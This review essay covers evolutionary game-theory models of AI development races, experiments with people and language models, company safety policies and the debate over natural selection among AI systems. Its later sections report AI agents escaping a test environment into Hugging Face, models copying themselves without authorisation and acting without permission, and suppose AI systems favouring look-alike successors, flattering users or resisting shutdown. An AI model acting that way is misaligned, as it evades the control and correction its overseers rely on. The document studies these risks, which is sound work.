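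Punishment can therefore reduce Unsafe play even when it harms the punisher as much as the offender. Han and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since in most social dilemmas punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

Punishment that slows its target much more than the punisher has a different drawback. Suppose it slows an Unsafe firm from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so that the punisher wins the race. Punishers can then spread even when the disaster risk is so low that firms would jointly earn more by playing Unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

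Rewards avoid that problem. A rewarding firm plays Safe and speeds up Safe rivals, at some cost to its own speed. Selection favours it over Unsafe when

p_r > 1 − (1 + net gain in speed) / (3s)

The net gain is the speed the reward adds minus the speed it takes from the giver. If each reward adds 1 and takes away 0.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 67%. If it takes away as much as it adds, the reward has no net effect.

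Rewarding firms never become common, because an ordinary Safe firm accepts rewards without giving any and so does better. They still help by displacing Unsafe firms. Ordinary Safe firms then displace the rewarding firms, after which Unsafe firms can return and restart the cycle. In the dilemma zone, rewards work better than punishment only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient much more.

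Han and colleagues recommend strong penalties when regulators know early on that the risk is high, and rewards when the risk is unknown, since rewards do little damage if it turns out to be low. This advice assumes that only the firms' payoffs matter. If a disaster would also do great harm to outsiders, being too lenient becomes the worse mistake, and penalties make sense at much lower levels of risk.

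### Voluntary commitments

A regulator that doesn't know the risk could also let firms choose whether to accept penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can pledge to play Safe before they race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. A firm that breaks it faces a penalty from its rival or an outside institution, but a firm that openly declines to pledge can play Unsafe without penalty.

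It may seem odd that this could work, since an Unsafe firm can simply decline. But the firms that make pledges successful play Safe only with rivals that also pledge, and play Unsafe against everyone else. Leaving aside the cost of arranging and enforcing pledges, the payoffs per round are:

| Disaster risk | Two pledging firms | One pledges, one declines | Two firms decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.0 each | 69.3 each | 69.3 each |
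| 60% | 51.0 each | 30.8 each | 30.8 each |

When the risk is 60%, a pledging firm does as well as a firm that declines when the two meet, and better when it meets another pledging firm, so pledges spread. When the risk is 10%, firms earn more by declining, and pledges die out. Firms adopt the strategy that earns them the most, even though no regulator has measured the risk.

The main difficulty is cheats, firms that pledge to play Safe but play Unsafe and can take the prize from a rival that keeps its word. Han and colleagues found few cheats when punishing slowed the punisher a little and the offender a lot, but some survived when it slowed both equally. Other firms keep their pledges but leave others to punish cheats, which weakens enforcement.

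Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares this scheme with the alternatives. Without penalties, Unsafe firms take over the dilemma zone. Penalising all Unsafe play reduces it there, but also at low risk, where Unsafe play raises firms' earnings. Penalising only broken pledges reduces Unsafe play in the dilemma zone without reducing it at low risk.

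The scheme relies on firms treating each rival differently. In the model, a firm can be Safe in its race with one company and Unsafe in its race with another. A real developer that competes with several rivals using one main model has to choose one level of caution for all of them. If one rival refuses to pledge, every other firm might then abandon its precautions. The freedom to decline also doesn't protect outsiders, because their losses don't affect whether a firm signs.

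### Regulators and users

Public penalties need enforcers, who have their own incentives. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations: users who decide whether to adopt AI, creators who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each population copy their more successful peers.

In the basic version, regulators get their funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything. Enforcement costs money, so lax regulators always do better and careful ones disappear. Raising the penalty for creators doesn't change this, because nobody imposes it. Creators then make unsafe products, which users keep using unless they do more harm than good, in which case users abandon AI.

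Alalawi and colleagues found that paying regulators for each unsafe creator they catch can produce an endless cycle. When many creators are unsafe, enforcement is profitable and regulators take it up. Creators respond by making safe products, so regulators have nobody to catch and earn nothing from enforcement. They stop enforcing, unsafe products return, and enforcement becomes profitable again.

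*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found the same weakness in a proposal for regulatory markets, in which AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator. Its model extends Han and colleagues' race. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests, and each company sees that choice before deciding how to develop its AI. A regulator that catches an Unsafe company forces it to slow down.

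They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money only when a regulator has missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose the payment is 2 per company and good tests cost 1. A regulator with good tests keeps 1, even if it deters every company and so never catches anyone. If it stops testing, companies that were Safe only because of the tests become Unsafe, the government discovers this, and the regulator gets nothing. With a bounty, a regulator that deterred every company would lose the 1 it spent on tests.

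This scheme still requires a government that can discover what private regulators have missed. Very generous payments can also lead to over-regulation when risk is low, though Bova and colleagues accept more generous payments when AI could greatly harm people outside the market.

Users can also discipline regulators if they know which ones do their job. In another version of Alalawi and colleagues' model, users adopt AI only when its regulator has a good reputation, so a lax regulator loses its funding. In simulations where that funding was worth 4 and enforcement cost 0.5, this could lead to effective regulation, safe products and full trust. When enforcement cost 5, the funding no longer justified it. Careful users then went without some AI products that would have benefited them even if unsafe.

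Later work suggests users' caution may not be enough. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) put language models in the roles of users, creators and regulators, and found that conditional trust could make cooperation worse. The amount of trust also varied with the language model used. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) found that journalists who investigate developers or regulators could give users the information they need, even in countries without AI regulation. But good investigations are expensive, so journalists need a reason to do them.

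*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can check products at a cost. Trusting a creator means checking it less often. Once most products are safe, checking seems like a waste of money. Suppose a creator earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs it 1, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.5. If the user always checks and leaves after one bad round, a safe product earns 3 per round, while an unsafe one averages 0.35 over ten rounds. If the user has stopped checking, the unsafe product earns 3.5 per round and the safe one still earns 3, so unsafe products spread again.

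A penalty greater than 1 would make safety the better choice even if users never checked. But it would not be enough if users had already given up on AI, because creators without customers have no income to pay for safety. When users can afford to check a product, they can lose less by trying it again. Bashir and colleagues find that AI becomes safe and widely used when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

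## How people, language models and companies behave in a race

Race models assume rules for how firms respond to one another, and real people may not follow them. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which paid volunteers played a short race between Safe and Unsafe development. The results supported neither of their preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether its maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected more caution at 90%. They had also expected players' general appetite for risk to predict their choices, but a gambling task that the volunteers completed beforehand did not predict how they raced.

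### The experiment

Each volunteer played a company and raced one other volunteer online. Each round had the same payoffs as in Han and colleagues' example, and Unsafe again moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

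The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner that had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 units each when the maximum risk is 60%, and only 7 when it is 90%. Players in the 90% group therefore had much more reason to avoid a race in which both chose Unsafe, but they played Unsafe just as often as the 60% group.

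After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.61). For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the chance rose to about 65%.

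This estimate may be too high, because some pairs played Unsafe more than others throughout the race. In such a pair, each player's moves would seem to follow the other's even if neither was reacting to the other. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model, which allows for differences between pairs, the coefficient falls to 0.28, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

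The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.30, so players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. But the effect of position depended on what had happened in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives these results for a player who would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level:

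| Previous round | Effect of each step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.30 | 57% |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −0.08 | 52% |
| Only the player played Unsafe | +0.17 | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.21 | 45% |

Falling behind is associated with noticeably more Unsafe play only in the first row, and that association is no longer statistically significant when the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. Position also depends partly on earlier choices, since players get ahead by playing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations shows that one move caused the next.

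### The four-strategy model

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Three also appear in Han and colleagues' race: always Safe, always Unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. The fourth also copies the rival's last move but starts with Unsafe. Players switch strategies by the Fermi rule and sometimes try one at random.

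Always playing Safe does badly in this model, even when the maximum risk is 90%. A rival can play Unsafe in the first round and then copy the Safe player for the rest of the race. The rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that Unsafe move carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

At a maximum risk of 90%, the conditionally safe strategy does best. Against an Unsafe rival it stays half a step behind, so it loses the race and avoids the risk of a setback. This result depends on the model's rule that only winners can suffer a setback. A real company that cut its precautions and still came second could also have an accident.

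When players strongly favour successful strategies, the model fits the data badly. *Humans Are More Diverse*, the study of language models that followed, reports that the model then predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The volunteers' actual rates after the first round were 64%, 56% and 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer match by making the preference for successful strategies very weak and having players often try strategies at random. With those settings, a player has a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 units more, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

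This fit is weak evidence that people use these four strategies. If all four were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe, because the strategies come in mirror-image pairs. A model with weak selection therefore starts out close to the observed rates, however the players decided on their moves. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies after seeing how people had played. They had only three rates to match, and quite different habits could probably produce the same three.

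The model did make one prediction in advance, that a lower maximum risk would produce a clearer difference. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added the 10% group, and its members did play Unsafe more often. However, they ran that group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, sex and age and account for the links between paired players, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

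### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the two-player race. Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human subjects, which makes sense only if the models can follow the game. A model can answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" in the right format without tracking who is ahead.

The study therefore includes an audit, in which a language model answered 685 questions about the game:

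| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The audited model, Qwen2.5-7B, could recall the rules almost perfectly but could rarely apply them to a race in progress, so good recall doesn't guarantee understanding. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and was not among the seven whose races the study compares with people's, so the audit doesn't show how well those seven followed the game. Some of them are much more capable and may have had little trouble.

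The seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 22% and 33%, and Google's three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to the human rate of 56%.

That similarity is misleading. The researchers trained a separate program to predict each group's next move. The rival's last move supplied 48% of the program's predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Averages also hide how Claude Opus 5 responded to risk. It played Unsafe 33% of the time overall, but almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People's races also varied much more than those of any one model.

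*Humans Are More Diverse* warns against reading a low Unsafe rate as a sign that a model cares about safety, because small changes to the instructions could produce completely different behaviour. Telling a model to play as a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the audited Qwen model various stories about what the race was for. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, although the game was identical. A player that understood the game would have no reason to play differently because of the letters, though the test did not fully separate the choice of letters from other differences between races.

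The study also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. In Han and colleagues' theory, having more players makes Unsafe play harder to displace. These races test this poorly because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

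### How companies respond to rivals

Two leading AI companies have written rules for responding to competitors into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards "more protective". This resembles conditionally safe play, except that OpenAI promised not to lower its safeguards all the way to the rival's level.

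Anthropic's rule for delaying dangerous models depends on its position in the race. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, had included a promise to delay such models before the company revised it in February 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

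As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic's revision is the clearest documented case of a company weakening a safety promise because of its rivals. But both policies describe what a company may do in future, so they are not evidence that either company has released a more dangerous model because a competitor did.

Weaker promises can also spread by imitation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice.

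Companies sometimes slow down. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Each had just had incidents in which its own models acted without authorisation, which would explain both pauses even if neither company copied the other.

Anthropic's next delay had no such trigger. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to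 projects such as alignment.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress expected in those six weeks still happens.

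Both judgements can be true, because a company can release a model weeks late and lose customers while the technology as a whole advances almost on schedule. To know whether Anthropic made a Safe move that put it at a disadvantage, we would need to know how much business or technical lead it gave up, and neither figure measures that. Readers of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs.

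Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay if the company keeps doing it while AI increasingly automates AI research. In the group's model, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because both estimates rely on that model, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

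Competition can also give companies a reason to keep their safety practices. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In evolutionary terms, caution raises a firm's fitness by helping it hire talented people. Amodei offers no figures and has an obvious interest in the story, but the mechanism is plausible, and the basic race models leave it out.

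He also cites competitors as a reason not to stop altogether, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies also said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a shared slowdown. Their statement is good evidence that insiders believe they are in a dilemma like the one in the models, though it doesn't show how large the payoffs are.

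### What the game leaves out

The volunteers could not talk, sign an agreement or ask a regulator to step in. The employees ask for that sort of coordination in their statement, so the experiment can't show whether it would work. The volunteers were also individuals playing for a bonus of at most £5, and had no boards, investors or staff who might resign over a decision.

The players knew far more about the race than any company does, because their screens showed each player's last move, progress and accumulated risk. Companies can conceal their strongest models, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay sets a company back or suits it. Nobody can reliably estimate an AI developer's chance of causing a disaster. If people barely respond to the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk when they are shown the number, it is hard to guess how they would respond to a risk that experts dispute.

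The game also fixes how much caution slows a player, since a Safe player always moves two thirds as fast as an Unsafe one. The burden of real precautions varies. Heath (2026) reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its AI systems added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the systems it covered. Those systems were only part of the company's internal use. A company can monitor its systems this way while rushing its testing, so its behaviour as a whole may be neither Safe nor Unsafe.

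Finally, a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk. Some players might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, and some might be less careful if others would bear most of the loss. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tested neither possibility.

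## Whether AI systems are subject to natural selection

In the race models, firms compete to develop AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety treats the AI systems themselves as the competitors. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selection could become dominant without producing selfish behaviour, so the two claims need separate tests.

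### Variation, retention and fitness among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because users want different things. For example, a company will adapt a general assistant to its own work, while an army will build a system for defence. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives a reason to expect less variation: training is so expensive, and new models depend so much on earlier ones, that developers will only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible designs. This limits how far and how fast selection can change AI systems, but selection needs only some variation to begin.

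Hendrycks considers retention easy to satisfy because developers build new versions by modifying old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse earlier designs, datasets and training environments. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that engineers can also replace large parts of a system at once or take them from a rival. A new model might then resemble a competitor's product more than its own predecessor, and it would be hard to say which was its parent.

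Hendrycks's best example of differences in fitness is the web browser. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Google's Chrome spread. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. But a product can also spread for reasons unrelated to its design. Hendrycks notes that Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer, since users couldn't remove it. An AI model preinstalled on a billion phones would have high fitness regardless of its quality, so we could learn little from its success about which traits selection favours.

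### A market built to meet the conditions

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether selection can act on language-model agents by creating all three conditions. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

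Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost one unit. Agents there initially used about 309 tokens per answer, enough to bankrupt them in the fifth round. A program replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned how the market paid them.

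When mistakes were heavily penalized, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When token use was heavily penalized, agents cut it to 160 tokens per answer, and accuracy fell to 10% because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied the others at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the prompts may improve accuracy by itself. In the Price equation, this improvement would be part of the transmission term. Selection may therefore explain only some of the rise to 94%, but the fall to 10% was in the opposite direction from any improvement due to rewriting.

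The experiment shows that selection can change how AI agents behave even when nobody alters the underlying model, but it doesn't measure how strong selection is among commercial AI systems, whose owners can rewrite a failing prompt or keep an unprofitable product running.

### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that the conditions are so minimal that breeding poodles meets them too, and that predicting which traits will spread requires knowing more about the process. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely an evolving population resembles a textbook case of natural selection. A process can therefore be more or less Darwinian.

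Whether AI systems are subject to natural selection depends partly on how accurately they are copied. After repairs, cells make at most about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Evolution needs copying to be this reliable, but also needs occasional errors to supply new variants. Computers can copy a model's weights exactly, so most differences between AI systems come from deliberate changes, such as further training. Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks for not settling whether copying errors or designers will be the main source of variation.

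Natural selection usually works through small variations, each of which has to survive before the next can build on it, but AI engineers partly understand what they are building and can replace a whole design in one step. When they do, their understanding explains much of the result, and a long history of selection explains less.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that borrowing across lineages weakens selection. Animals inherit from their parents, but AI developers can take ideas from any competitor, especially one that publishes its models. The resulting family tree is so tangled that it is hard to say which lineage is succeeding. But borrowing can also help a particular trait spread faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria. If AI developers borrow heavily, it makes more sense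 to track the fitness of a technique than that of a whole model.

Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent designers the most important dimension. People influence which variants exist and, more importantly, which ones survive. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich answer that it matters greatly for predictions. For example, people bred many kinds of dog to be gentle by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding, whereas selection in the wild might have favored the aggressive ones.

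### Domesticated and feral systems

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. Domestication is a matter of degree, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems were still thoroughly domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided what to develop and release. GPT-4, in their example, did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models.

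Domesticated does not mean safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would be a grave danger if they competed and reproduced without human supervision for many generations. They compare such "feral" AI to computer viruses, which copy themselves without permission. Most viruses make identical copies and so don't evolve. Escaped AI systems would therefore also need a source of variation. Even without human control over reproduction, their evolution might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own changes.

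### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios that roughly match domesticated and feral evolution. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, whatever survives and spreads in an open environment becomes more common, and human control erodes.

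Tierra, a computer program Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, shows how an ecosystem scenario can work. Inside a sealed environment, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, without anyone setting them a goal. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that some programs evolved into parasites, which saved effort by using the copying machinery of nearby programs, and that their hosts then evolved resistance.

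Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than living things, partly because it could inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built at work, but an AI system could pass on what it had learned, for instance if a developer copied its improved weights into the next version. AI systems could also improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Harris models this process mathematically.

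These features are part of why Boudry and Friederich call AI development less Darwinian. Both sides can be right, because a process can resemble natural selection less and still change AI systems faster. How dangerous that is depends on who directs the changes.

The PNAS paper also challenges the comparison with domestic animals. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, traits that don't help them escape, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. His example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a drive to escape. But a chess program can only play chess, while an AI agent that gets better at programming also gets better at finding security flaws and copying files.

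Another objection is that anyone can download, modify and copy open-weight models. Müller and colleagues think that with so many people selecting for different things, the process looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that farming was never centralised, since thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, often without a plan. Boudry adds that if the people selecting AI systems have varied tastes, the systems are less likely to all evolve in the same direction.

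Boudry is right that selection by many people differs from selection by no one. But each person's control over the AI systems they use doesn't add up to control of the whole population. For example, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from everyone else, even though each user can delete their own copy. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment also shows that people can set the rules without choosing the outcome. They charged agents for tokens, and the market filled with agents that gave wrong answers.

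In a July 2026 PNAS commentary condensed from his essay, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the estimate of how close that danger was "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding by humans could go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures.

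In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is a risk but notes that breeders selected animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years before anyone understood genes. Neither argument settles whether AI is escaping human selection. A hidden fault can cause a disaster even while people still control every copy.

The reply's evidence on self-copying is more directly relevant to that question. It cites one experiment in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions to do so, and another in which they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. Müller and colleagues say that this ability did not evolve, but that it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. Boudry's second essay does not discuss either experiment.

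Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in its own reproduction, because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. That may be true of a single copy but is less convincing for a family of models. If a flattering assistant attracts more users and its developer trains the next version to keep them, flattery spreads through the choices of people who may never have wanted it. Boudry and Friederich themselves wrote that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

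The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues want policy to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because that range includes the collapse of society. Boudry objects that such caution can also do harm. His example is the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic over a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Even so, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the remaining dispute is mainly about how near the danger is.

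### Hard cases

Suppose one company's AI assistant wins customers by acting without asking for confirmation, and rival companies add the same feature. The rivals write their own code, so no AI system has reproduced. But the feature meets Lewontin's conditions, because assistants differ in whether they have it, new versions keep it, and it spreads when it succeeds. Managers decide whether to copy it, which makes this domesticated evolution even if competition limits their freedom to refuse. They may feel they have no choice, for example, if customers leave assistants that keep asking for confirmation.

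Developers have less control over what a model inherits when it learns from another model's outputs. In distillation, a company trains a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new model picks up some of the old one's behaviour without receiving its weights. The company chooses to do this, but may not know everything the new model learns from the answers.

Developers also train models on web pages, some of which contain text written by AI systems. If one model wrote 80% of the AI text in a dataset and another wrote 20%, the next model may learn more habits from the first, even though nobody chose it as a source. Developers can limit this by filtering out AI text they can recognise.

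The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the PNAS paper discusses, automates more of the process. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards open-ended evolution, but Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which largely determine which agents have descendants.

An AI system that helps choose its own successor is harder to classify. Suppose a company's current model examines 1,000 candidates and recommends three, and a manager picks one. The manager has the final say, but the AI rejected 997 candidates and the manager rejected only two. If the AI favoured candidates that resembled it, the manager could not tell from the shortlist. Humans still formally control reproduction, but that control is much more effective if the manager can inspect the rejected candidates and overrule the AI.

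### What would show that selection has left human hands

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking whether agents can create new copies, whether changes persist, what produces variation, what makes some variants succeed, and what the agents can reach, such as cloud computing or robots. These checks would identify systems that are able to evolve. A company could run a system with all five properties while its staff still decided which versions to keep, so showing that control had been lost would take further evidence:

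| What investigators would need to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI systems copy themselves without permission | Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened |
| The copies obtain computing power and keep themselves running | The PNAS paper says that people still provide maintenance |
| Copies differ, and their descendants keep the differences | Pilgrim and colleagues produced this in an experiment they controlled |
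| Some variants spread because of those differences, despite efforts to remove them | None of the papers in the exchange reports a case |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Readers commenting on Boudry's second essay cited this against him. The incident shows that AI agents can escape containment, but for natural selection to follow, the agents would also have had to leave lasting copies with inherited differences that made some spread more than others.

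A variant can become more common without selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' runs without selection, each founding agent began as 5% of the population, but by the end the most successful founder's descendants made up 32% on average, through chance alone. Investigators would therefore have to compare a variant's growth with what chance would produce, and check whether people were choosing to run it.

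The most direct evidence of natural selection would come from a failed attempt to shut down every copy of a variant. If the surviving copies produced descendants that were better at avoiding shutdown, selection would be working against human choices. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control would favour such variants, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. To detect this early, investigators would need to know which system descended from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep ancestry records that cover prompts, memories and tools as well as models.

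## Whether selection makes AI systems act against people

Selection can change AI systems without turning them against people, because the traits that spread depend on what buyers, developers and rivals reward. Hendrycks further argues that these rewards will usually favour selfish systems, and that what restrains selfishness among animals and people is unlikely to protect people from AI.

### What counts as selfish

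In the evolutionary sense, a selfish trait helps itself spread to the detriment of others, with or without intent. Male lions know nothing about genes, but they often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males care for all cubs would become less common.

Hendrycks applies the word "selfish" broadly to AI. A system that puts a worker out of a job by automating it counts as selfish, and so does an app that makes it harder to stop scrolling. Even an AI that sacrifices itself for similar AIs counts, because it helps to spread the information they share. This broad definition makes his premise easier to satisfy but less alarming, since it would also cover the first spreadsheet programs if they put bookkeepers out of work. The more alarming claim is the narrower one that systems will spread because they deceive people, gather power or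 resist being switched off.

One of his reasons is that weaker constraints leave a system with more options. Suppose a shortcut earns a company 10 but is illegal, with a fine of 100. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the company gains 5 on average by taking the shortcut, and if the chance is 20%, it loses 10. An AI with the rule "never break the law" refuses in both cases, while one with the rule "don't get caught" takes the shortcut only when the expected gain is positive. This advantage depends on the second AI judging its chances correctly. A customer who would have to pay the fine might also prefer the first AI.

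His other reason doesn't require any lawbreaking. Suppose a company can remove one AI system in a minute, while another is tied into its payroll and customer accounts. If the company has to cut one, it will probably cut the first. Systems that are hard to switch off would then become more common even if none of them tried to survive.

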